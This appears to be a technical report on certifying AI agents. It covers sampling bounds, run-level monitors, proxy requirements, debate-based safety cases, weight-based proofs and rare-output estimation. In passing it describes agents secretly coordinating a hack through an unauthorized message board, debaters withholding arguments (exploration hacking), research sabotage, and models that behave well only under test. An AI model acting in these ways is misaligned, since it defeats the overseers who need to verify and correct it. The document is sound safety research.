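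A reward machine uses memory to track which of a few conditions the run is in, such as "balanced" or "half done", and bases the reward on that condition. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), this turns a reward that depends on the history into an ordinary one, so standard training methods work again. For a spending limit, the memory would be a running total.

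A certifier who scores finished runs doesn't need such a machine, because the complete record already contains the history. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that rewards for single steps have historically appealed more for ease of computation than for what they can express. A developer can train with these rewards and still certify the finished agent with a loss on whole runs.

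### Limits without a deadline

"Never delete the backups" is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "Eventually hand back control" is a liveness property, and no finite record can prove a violation because the agent might still hand back control at the next step.

The liveness property is easier to certify here. The tester can set a deadline of 100 steps and count every later handover as a failure. This test is stricter than the property, so an upper bound on its failure rate also holds for the property. If the agent meets the deadline in all of 3,000 independent runs, the rule of three gives a failure rate of at most about 0.1%, so the agent eventually hands back control in at least about 99.9% of runs.

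For the backups, a deadline makes the test weaker. An agent that deletes them with probability one in a million at each step has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 runs of 100 steps without doing so, yet if it runs forever it is certain to delete them. A finite test can certify that the backups are safe for 100 steps but not that they are safe for good. (For "eventually hand back control and never take it again", a finite record can't even show that one run succeeded.)

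Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with symbols for "always" and "eventually". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, study when an agent can learn to satisfy them in an unknown environment. They require a PAC guarantee, which here means that the agent is very likely to have a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of interactions. The limit may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They prove that this is possible for a rule only if there is a fixed number of steps after which the run so far always determines whether the rule is satisfied.

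Their explanation uses two environments, each with two actions that we can picture as buttons. In one, each press of the left button leads to the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing, while the right button has the same chance of leading to a dead end. In the other environment, the buttons are swapped. Until a press has some effect, the learner can only guess which button is right, and $N$ presses all do nothing with probability $(1-p)^N$. To succeed with probability $1-\delta$ in both environments, it needs at least

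$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

presses. For 95% confidence this is about 2,300 presses if $p$ is 0.001 and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know $p$, no finite number is enough. The rule "never enter the dead end" has the same problem, so the result covers safety properties too. With a deadline of 100 steps and $p$ at one in a million, by contrast, choosing the wrong button makes almost no difference.

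The theorem is about learning a policy, which is harder than a certifier's task of testing a finished agent. It matters when a developer claims that the training method itself guarantees the rule. Such a guarantee needs an extra assumption about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives a guarantee that depends on how long a run must be to resemble the environment's long-run behaviour. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, note that knowing the smallest non-zero transition probability is also enough.

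Their own method doesn't require this knowledge. It starts with a guess at the smallest probability, halves the guess at every stage, and is certain to produce only optimal policies from some stage onward. But that stage depends on unknown features of the environment, so a developer who stops the training can't tell whether the method has reached it.

Discounting later rewards is a common way to handle endless runs, but it can reverse the ranking of agents. With a discount of 1% per step, an agent that always hands back control at step 200 scores 0.13, while one that hands it back immediately in half its runs and never in the other half scores 0.5. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof by Alur and colleagues (2022) that no translation of goals of this kind into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimal solutions.

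### One long run, or many in one environment

Suppose an agent serves a company for years and keeps notes between days. On its first day, there is a 10% chance that it wrongly writes down that refunds need no approval. If it does, it breaks the refund rule every day from then on. A tester who watches one copy for a year has a 90% chance of seeing no violations in 365 days. If the tester then treated the days as independent, they would estimate a violation rate of at most 0.8%, although the true average across copies is 10%.

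When an agent has memory, its whole deployment counts as a single example. From one deployment without a violation, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 95% of deployments would fail. To lower this bound to 5%, the tester would need 59 separate copies that each complete the year without a violation. A less demanding option is to copy the agent with its present memory many times and run each copy for a week. This gives a valid bound for the coming week, but not for a week next year, when the agent's memory will be different.

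Using copies of the same model is not a problem in itself. The bounds concern one fixed model, so runs with separately drawn tasks and no contact between them are independent in the required sense. Contact between the copies breaks this independence. If every pair of agents has correlation $\rho$ between their losses, the average over $n$ agents is only as precise as an average over

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

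independent ones. At $\rho=0.1$, 1,200 agents are worth about ten, and adding more never gets the figure above ten.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board.

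A tester can therefore count each agent as a separate example only after checking that the agents couldn't communicate. If they could, the whole group counts as one example.

### What a monitor can enforce during a run

Some limits don't require sampling because a monitor can block any action that would break them. A payment system that refuses any purchase that would take the total above $100 enforces the spending limit in every run, provided that all purchases go through it. The monitor has to keep track of earlier purchases. Many guards for AI agents don't do this because they approve each action separately.

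In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) study what such guards miss. Their policy has five parts: intent, purpose, provenance (where information came from), consent and delegation. They divide violations of the policy into eight classes and work out what information a monitor needs to catch each one.

| Violation | What the monitor needs | Can it enforce the rule within one run? |
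|---|---|---|
| Action outside the user's task | the user's intent | yes |
| Labelled data used for the wrong purpose | purpose labels | yes |
| Output from an untrusted source | a record of where data came from | yes |
| One disclosure beyond what the user agreed to | the consent for each action | yes |
| Delegated authority used without a fresh check | the state of each delegation | yes |
| Disclosures that together exceed the consent | a running total | yes |
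| Labelled data reaching a forbidden output | tracking of labels through the run | only with some false alarms |
| Disclosure that depends on unauthorized context | a second run | no, unless it also blocks acceptable runs |

In a test with a live agent, tracking the running total prevented violations that checking each action separately missed. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, handled calendar tasks in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked each action against the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60 runs, which is no clear improvement. A guard that kept a running total prevented all violations and blocked none of 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

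Sixty clean runs show only that the violation rate is below 4.9% at 95% confidence. The guard's rule gives stronger assurance because it denies every disclosure past the limit, but this depends on every disclosure passing through the guard and being measured correctly.

The last row of the table is a hyperproperty. In Pandey and colleagues' example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. It offers 10 o'clock if her busy hour is an ordinary meeting and 11 o'clock if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable on its own, so a monitor that never blocks an acceptable run has to approve both.

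Nine language models checked this example one action at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked it. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in 3 trials but also blocked a harmless version once. All nine caught an obvious violation every time. When shown both runs together, eight models flagged the pair in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The 30 trials were three repetitions of ten scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 30 separate scenarios would be. Pandey and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate for the paired judgments, and a judge that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30.

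No leak appeared in 80 runs of a scheduling test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% at 95% confidence. The first analysis had reported a statistically significant leak that was stable across random seeds, but the raw replies showed that the assistant had offered the same times in both conditions. The analysis program had been counting a difference in wording as a leak.

Their survey of six published guard designs found none that compares runs. They judged the designs from the published descriptions without running the software, and their own tasks were synthetic. A developer can also prevent the scheduling leak without a monitor by having the assistant write its offer from a calendar that shows only free and busy times. The reason for a busy hour then can't influence the offer, though the assistant also can't use that information for legitimate purposes.

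## Certifying a measurable substitute

An assistant that sees which hours on a calendar are busy, but not why, can't leak the reasons. Honesty and corrigibility can't be guaranteed by withholding information, so certifiers usually measure something else that has a per-example loss and argue that it is close enough to the property they want. MASK, for example, treats a model's answers to neutral prompts as its beliefs.

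### The procedure

The certifier has four things to do:

1. choose a substitute that has a per-example loss;
2. bound its expected loss with fresh examples;
3. state the linking assumption that connects the substitute with the property;
4. look for evidence on that assumption outside the test itself.

Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that doesn't mislead customers. Its substitute is the verdict of a reviewer who compares each answer with the policy document. Reviewers either flag a misleading answer or miss it, so

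$$\Pr(\text{misleading})\le\Pr(\text{flagged})+\Pr(\text{misleading and not flagged}).$$

Suppose the reviewers flag 30 of 3,000 answers. If the insurer splits the 5% error probability equally between the two terms, the exact binomial bound on the flagging rate is 1.4%. To bound the other term, the insurer draws 300 unflagged answers at random and interviews the customers who received them. If none of these answers misled anyone, the bound is 1.2%. The two bounds add up to about 2.6%, at 95% confidence.

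The link in this example has its own loss, which just takes more compute to measure. For honesty, nobody has a check that reveals what the model believed, even with more compute, so the second term has to be assumed. More tests can't reduce it, just as they can't reduce the label error in MASK.

Having a hidden goal is a property of the whole model, so the link between the measurable substitute and that property either holds or fails entirely. A typical link is "a model that passes this audit has no hidden goal". If a certifier thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this link is false, raising the audit's statistical confidence from 95% to 99.9% does not reduce that chance.

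### How training can weaken the link

Suppose 2% of the insurer's answers mislead customers. Most of these (1.8% of all answers) contain plain errors, which the reviewers flag. The rest (0.2% of all answers) are technically correct but leave a false impression, and the reviewers miss them. The reviewers therefore catch 90% of misleading answers.

The insurer now trains the assistant to avoid flags. If the assistant learns to be accurate, only 0.2% of its answers still mislead. If it learns to convey the same falsehoods in technically correct wording, 2% still mislead and the reviewers catch none of them. The flagging rate is zero in both cases, so an insurer that still assumes a 90% catch rate can't tell which one happened. It has to repeat the interviews with the trained assistant.

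Training can have this effect without anything like deception. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a self-driving system that learns to predict what human drivers do. Suppose a hazard appears in one scene in 100,000, and the system assigns a 50% probability to driving into it. With the usual logarithmic loss, this adds 0.69 nats to the loss in that scene, or about 0.000007 nats to the average. If the system also lowers its average loss by 0.001 nats by predicting more exactly how people drift within a wide lane, that gain is more than a hundred times larger, so the average loss improves even though the car has become more dangerous.

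### Sampling requirements as well as examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to replace the single substitute with a whole family of them. They call each member a proxy, but it amounts to a requirement. It is a triple $(\ell,D,\tau)$ of a loss, a distribution of examples and a threshold, the highest expected loss that is acceptable. One requirement could limit the prediction loss on ordinary roads, and another the collision rate in hazardous scenes. A distribution $\mathcal T$ gives each requirement its probability of turning up, and the aim is to find a model $h$ for which

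$$\Pr_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big)$$

is small. A model gets no credit for beating a threshold, so better lane-keeping can't make up for collisions. The developer can also give the hazard requirement as much weight as they like, however rare hazards are on the road.

They call this Aligned-PAC learning. Ordinary PAC learning concerns whether success on sampled examples extends to new examples, and Aligned-PAC learning adds the question of whether success on the requirements used in training extends to new requirements.

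To test a finished model, they measure how far its expected loss exceeds each threshold and square the excess, counting 0 if it meets the requirement. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The misalignment gap is the average squared excess over the whole family minus the average over the training requirements. Their validation theorem covers a simple design in which the tester draws $N$ requirements from the family and $N$ from the training set, with $k$ fresh examples for each. The estimated gap is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

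$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil,\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac1\varepsilon\right\rceil.$$

For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, $N$ is 3,506 and $k$ is 10. The tester needs 35,060 examples from 3,506 fresh requirements and another 35,060 from the training requirements, for a total of 70,120.

The proof adds two errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average over 3,506 requirements is off by at most 0.025. Using only $k = 10$ examples per requirement adds at most $1/(4k)$, which is also 0.025. This second error is a bias, because squaring turns chance fluctuations into apparent violations. If a model's true loss exactly equals its threshold, ten examples will put it above the threshold about as often as below, and only the overshoots count. Each average is therefore within 0.05 of its true value, and the difference between two averages is within 0.1 of the true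 difference.

An error of 0.1 on this scale is large. Even if the model meets every training requirement and the estimated gap is zero, the average squared excess over the family could still be 0.1. A model would reach that figure by failing 37% of the time on every requirement when each allows 5%. Cutting the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples, and still allows an excess of 10 percentage points on every requirement.

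Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a design that tests most requirements with a few examples each and a few requirements with many. The number of examples then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^3$, and they prove that in general no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With the constants in their proof, however, this design needs about four million examples for an error of 0.1, and it needs fewer examples than the simple design only at errors of about 0.0015 or less.

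### A pass/fail version

Another of their theorems suits a certifier better. Draw $n$ requirements, test each with $k$ examples, and accept the model only if its measured loss is within the threshold every time. If the true loss exceeds a threshold by more than a margin $\gamma$, the model still passes that requirement with probability at most $e^{-2k\gamma^2}$, which is at most 1/2 when $k\ge\ln2/(2\gamma^2)$. If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the family has such an excess, each draw exposes the model with probability at least $\varepsilon/2$, so

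$$\Pr(\text{all }n\text{ pass})\le\Big(1-\frac\varepsilon2\Big)^n\le e^{-n\varepsilon/2}.$$

This is at most $\delta$ when $n\ge2\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. With 60 requirements and 35 examples each (2,100 in total), a tester can certify at 95% confidence that the model exceeds at most 10% of the thresholds by more than 10 points.

The test protects against accepting a bad model, but it often rejects good ones. Suppose every threshold is a 5% failure rate and the model fails only 1% of the time. With 35 examples per requirement, two failures are enough to miss a threshold, so the model passes all 60 requirements only about 5% of the time. With 200 examples per requirement, or 12,000 in total, it would almost always pass.

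### What the family has to contain

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that every guarantee here applies only to the chosen family of requirements. The fresh requirements must be independent draws from that family, and someone must be able to produce thousands of them. They suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, but warn that it may share blind spots with the model under test. The system may also write many near-duplicates. If 3,506 requirements are variations on 50 themes, the sample looks broad but leaves most of the developer's intention untested.

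An average over requirements can also hide a serious failure, just as an average over examples can. "Never disable the stop command" might make up one in 1,000 of the family. A model that always violates it can still be well within the 10% allowance, and a random sample of 60 requirements would include it only 6% of the time. The developer can give it more weight or test it separately, but only if they think of it beforehand.

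Each requirement in the family still needs its own loss. The requirement that a model state only what it believes has none, so it can't belong to the family, and adding requirements about factual accuracy doesn't change that. By the mixing test, no family of single-run requirements can express consistency either, though requirements whose examples are pairs of runs can.

Mixing also matters for their proposed training method. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements with the largest violations, and then picks one of the models at random for each run. Under strong assumptions about training, this mixture meets every training requirement, but the individual models may not. For example, if one model has a collision rate of 4% in fog and zero at night, and another has the reverse, an equal mixture of the two meets a 2% limit in both conditions. They say it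 is an open question how many training requirements a learner needs before its success extends to new ones.

### Agreement with a human label

When there are too many replies for people to read, a language model often judges them, and its verdicts determine the loss. Those verdicts may differ from the ones a person would give. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* bounds how often a judge's "safe" or "unsafe" disagrees with human or expert labels. It uses a compression bound, so a developer can train and certify the judge on the same data.

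The method depends on changing an existing judge very little. For Llama-Guard-3-8B, the smallest change is one 2-bit number for each of 32 layers plus a shared 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in all. LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by adding small matrices to its weights, takes 0.8 million to 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and the bound is useless even with 300,567 examples.

On that dataset, BeaverTails, the upper bounds on how often the most compact versions of five judges disagree with the labels range from 17% to 23%. With so many examples, an 80-bit description adds only about one percentage point to each bound, so most of the bound reflects real disagreement rather than slack. The compact versions have error rates on test data 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with LoRA.

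The BeaverTails replies come from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and the certificate covers only replies from that source. Another dataset, Egida, mixes replies from ten models, and a certificate for the mixture doesn't apply to any single model. The developer also needs a new certificate if the system prompt or the mix of user prompts changes, or if the monitored model is trained to satisfy the judge, since that training changes the source of replies. If the judge itself hasn't changed, certifying it again requires new human labels but no retraining.

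Suppose the source of replies does match, and a judge with a certified disagreement rate of 17% flags 1% of the replies. People might then consider up to 18% of them unsafe. A lower disagreement rate helps less than it seems to when unsafe replies are rare. If 1% of replies are unsafe, a judge that calls every reply safe agrees with people 99% of the time but misses every unsafe one. For monitoring, it is more useful to certify a bound on the share of unsafe replies that the judge misses.

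### Debate as a substitute for honesty

People can't label replies they don't understand. To get around this, Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that a true answer would be easier to defend than a false one.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by giving false results. The paper defines honesty as giving correct answers, which is what this report calls truthfulness, so it needs no label for what the agent believes. Nobody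 can check the answers directly, so the safety case uses success in debate as a substitute for correctness.

The link between winning a debate and being right depends on a hypothetical procedure. It is a tree that contains every argument, every counterargument and so on, with a human verdict at the end of each branch. Running it would be infeasible, but Buhl and colleagues suppose that it would nearly always arrive at the truth. A debate follows a single branch, which strong debaters choose by anticipating the others. Its result is therefore evidence about the result of the full tree, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

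This can go wrong if a debater wins with an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. The sketch therefore uses a new form of debate in which one player breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. Its designers expect obfuscated arguments to lose, but the method requires that the conclusion not depend on small changes in those probabilities. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for this assumption blank. They are also concerned about errors that human judges share, because these reward the same false answers every time instead of averaging out over training as random mistakes do.

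Exploration hacking is another gap in the training guarantee. A debater might avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. Training would then appear to have converged even though better play was available. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but know of no robust guarantee.

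| Claim in the safety case | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has led to nearly optimal debating | a proof that good debaters of practical size exist, and diminishing returns from training | no guarantee against exploration hacking |
| Nearly optimal debaters are rarely wrong | a proof that debate imitates the full tree, and trial debates with human judges | shared human errors, and sensitivity to small changes |
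| The error rate stays low in use | continued training on the answers given in use | updates may come too slowly |
| So few errors can't cause a disaster | analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | subtle sabotage over a long time |

When Buhl and colleagues wrote, experiments had shown that debate made judges more accurate if the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this hadn't carried over to settings without such an advantage. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

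### When an average is enough

The last claim in the table is what allows the developer to work with an average error rate. Buhl and colleagues take the condition from Christiano, who calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let $\rho$ be the most harm that any one decision can do, and $k$ the number of decisions before the developer can retrain the system. The situation is low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Over $T$ decisions, the total loss relative to an aligned system should then be at most of the order of

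$$\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon' T,$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that remains after training. The first term is the cost of adapting to new situations, and per decision it shrinks over time. (The square root comes from a theorem about convex losses, so for neural networks it is an expectation rather than a proven bound.) The second term is the steady cost of the remaining errors.

Both terms are proportional to $\rho$. If a wrong answer costs at most \$1,000 and 0.1% of answers are wrong, the expected total cost of 100,000 answers is at most \$100,000. If a wrong answer could cost as much as a billion dollars, the bound rises to \$100 billion. The difference comes from the setting in which the system is used, since the error rate is the same in both cases.

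The sketch therefore restricts the agent to an offline datacentre, where it works for about 12 hours, sends out a research paper and has its environment reset. The paper must survive several debates about whether it is true before anyone uses it. (Repeating the debate helps against chance errors, but a claim that exploits a bias humans share could pass every time.) Sabotage should then require many bad actions in one session, more than the error rate allows.

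This step needs more than the average error rate, because the errors may be concentrated in a few sessions. Suppose a session has 1,000 actions and sabotaging a paper requires 50 bad ones. An agent that behaves perfectly in 98% of sessions and takes 50 bad actions in each of the rest has an error rate of 0.1%, but over 250 sessions it would sabotage about five papers. To rule this out, the developer has to treat each session as one example and bound the share of sessions with 50 or more bad actions. Buhl and colleagues add that the agent must not be able to coordinate across sessions, since errors could otherwise accumulate from one to the next.

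The low-stakes condition fails for an agent that could do irreversible harm in one step, so the developer can't wait for a mistake and then retrain. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, propose adversarial training, which again depends on how well the search finds failures. Buhl and colleagues hope to apply debate to candidate actions before the agent carries them out. They expect this to reduce the harm from errors but not remove the problem.

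### Measured rates and judgements

According to Buhl and colleagues, by 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing similar documents. Such documents mix measured rates with judgements, and readers have to treat the two differently.

Anthropic reported that the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a measurement, so a reader can ask how Anthropic counted the remarks, which prompts it used and how many of them were independent, and then compute a margin of error. Anthropic's description of the effect of test awareness on Claude Opus 4.8 as "modest" is a judgement. Measurements inform it, but no sample size makes it more certain that the effect is also modest in situations nobody has tested. "The model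 has no hidden goal" would also be a judgement, even if it directly followed a table of pass rates.

Every linking assumption is a judgement, so judgements belong in a safety case, but they can become outdated when a developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of safety cases for AI alignment. In industries with a long tradition of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce possible harms, but safety cases for alignment are rarely used this way.

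Buhl and colleagues state their four claims as simply true or false, but recommend using probabilities in a real case. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, the whole argument has up to a 40% chance of failing. Even if the developer collected enough data to remove all doubt about the error rate in use, the chance of failure could still be as high as 30%.

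## Proving a property from the weights

A linking assumption often includes a guess about how the model behaves on inputs that nobody could test. For example, the assumption "a model that passes this audit has no hidden goal" includes a guess about how the model would act outside the audit. A certifier who has the model's weights may be able to replace part of that guess with a proof, because the weights determine how the model responds to every possible input.

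### What the weights add

Testing supports a claim about an average over a distribution. A proof from the weights can support a claim of the form

$$\ell(h,x)=0\quad\text{for every }x\in R,$$

where $R$ is a region of inputs, such as every prompt of up to 100 tokens. The certifier draws no sample, so there is no confidence level and no gap between the test distribution and deployment, as long as deployment stays inside $R$. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test gains nothing from doing so, since the proof covers test prompts and real prompts alike.

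A proof from the weights supplies the missing inputs. It can also supply a missing second run, because the certifier can combine two copies of the network into one, as Clarkson and Schneider do with systems, and prove that the copies' outputs match regardless of which secret each receives.

A proof can't supply a missing label, because the claim above still contains a per-example loss. For honesty, that loss needs a formula for the model's belief. Suppose the certifier defines belief as the sign of a particular weighted sum of activations in layer 20. The claim that the model's statements always match this sign is then precise, and someone might prove it. But if the sum tracks what a person would conclude from the prompt, as in the human simulator, the model may still be lying even though the proof is correct. The definition of belief now includes the linking assumption. Proving that a model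 has no internal representation of a goal would similarly require defining "represents the goal" in terms of weights and activations.

Claims about behaviour need formulas too. To prove that a coding assistant never tries to copy itself, the certifier needs a program that recognizes a copying attempt in the assistant's output. The region $R$ also has to include everything that outside servers might send back.

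### Checking every input in a region

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear function. A computer can then quickly find its lowest output on the part of the region where that pattern occurs. Exact verification has to cover every pattern. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$, so practical tools try to rule out large groups at once. Katz and colleagues (2017) used this approach in a tool called Reluplex to verify properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but mostly to show that small changes to a given image don't alter its label.

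Bound propagation is faster and less precise. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. For example, in $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method gives a lower bound of −1. The true minimum is 0. The bound is too low because the method combines the lowest value of the first term with the highest value of the second, although these occur at different $x$. If we split the range of $x$ in half and bound each half separately, the lower bound rises to −0.5. With four equal pieces, it rises to −0.25.

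Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, tried the simplest version of this method on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units. The network's output had to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. Bound propagation proved this for a smaller square covering 49% of the area. It was inconclusive for squares covering 64% or more, and for the full square it gave a lower bound of only 0.0002.

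Agarwal presents this failure as an example of a general impossibility, but exact verification could easily determine whether the network meets the requirement. Each unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most $1+32+496=529$ pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output there is at a corner, and a laptop can check every corner in well under a second. The check might show that the network violates the requirement, since it was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

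### Proofs built on an explanation

Verification tools usually use only a network's architecture and weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also use an explanation of how the network works. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to name the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

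The model's attention mechanism gives larger numbers more weight, with each increase of 1 multiplying the weight by about 3.4. The model then copies the numbers that get the most weight. The attention output is a weighted average, so if no single smaller number can make the model give a wrong answer, a mixture of smaller numbers can't either. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct values: the maximum, the last number and one other.

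Shorter proofs replace more of the model with approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximation leaves out. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct values | 34 million | 95.3% |
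| Use the full explanation to avoid checking triples of values | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, bounding more of the parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 points. The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% has the same cause as the loose bound in the ReLU example. The proof takes the worst case of each part separately, even when those worst cases can't occur together. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation better.

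All these bounds are on average accuracy, for which sampling gives a higher lower bound. If 8 of 10,000 random sequences fail, the exact binomial bound shows that accuracy is above 99.8% at 95% confidence. The 95.3% bound is certain, but it allows errors on nearly 800,000 sequences and doesn't identify which ones. A certifier worried about one particular failure would have to prove a bound on a loss that measures only that failure.

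*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine permutations of five objects. The proof ran about three times as fast as checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

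The main obstacle to proving properties of larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small errors that no explanation accounts for. Ten thousand independent errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 100. A proof that can't show they cancel has to allow for 10,000. Even in the one-layer model, approximating three matrices separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Deep networks have many more places where these errors can build up.

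### Estimating rare outputs

One way around this obstacle is to accept an estimate instead of a proven bound. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on estimating how often a model does things too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for this on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method could run the model 65,536 times to estimate how often a given token would be its top choice for the next token, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers measured the true rates using 4.3 billion runs.

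Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target token, then corrects for the bias. Suppose an input that produces the token normally turns up once in a million draws, and importance sampling makes it turn up half the time. Each hit then counts as two millionths, so the average is still one in a million. The method fails when it can't find such an input, as with a well-hidden trigger.

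Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton's main version collects 65,536 records of the activations just before the output in ordinary runs and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial records, and counts how many would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the way they are split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both methods beat plain sampling.

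*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids the independence assumption by estimating the rare event's probability in stages. For example, a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token and generates new ones near them. It draws these from a fitted model of typical activations, so the estimate still depends on how well that model fits extreme activations.

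Which estimator is better depends on how errors are weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's score penalizes underestimates more, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The older extrapolation method could do better on this score because it tends to overestimate. A certifier would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is high enough.

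Unlike these methods, which all run the model at least some of the time, ARC's latest method never runs it. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a formula for the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes it. They track the means, the correlations and a limited number of cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve. They apply the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks without attention, with random weights.

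In the rare-event test, the networks had four layers of 256 units, and the event occurred when an output unit's signal exceeded 3. The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, which would almost always contain no such event. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary averages, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy when networks of a fixed depth are wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and bounds the error on average over random weights, so the error for a particular network could be much larger.

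The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that if such estimates worked for the most capable models, developers should be able to catch a deceptive model during training, even if its behaviour looked harmless on every training input. That would do much to supply the inputs missing from tests for hidden goals, although someone would still have to formally define the harmful event and the input distribution.

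Trained networks are much harder than random ones, because the method ignores fine details of the distribution that training can make important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of sampling, without sampling, on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained models. Random networks aren't solved either, since the method gets worse as they get deeper. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on the method for networks with eight hidden layers, with at least $100,000 in prizes planned for later rounds.

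In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC's plan assumes that every computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training. The director thinks the first assumption is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds.

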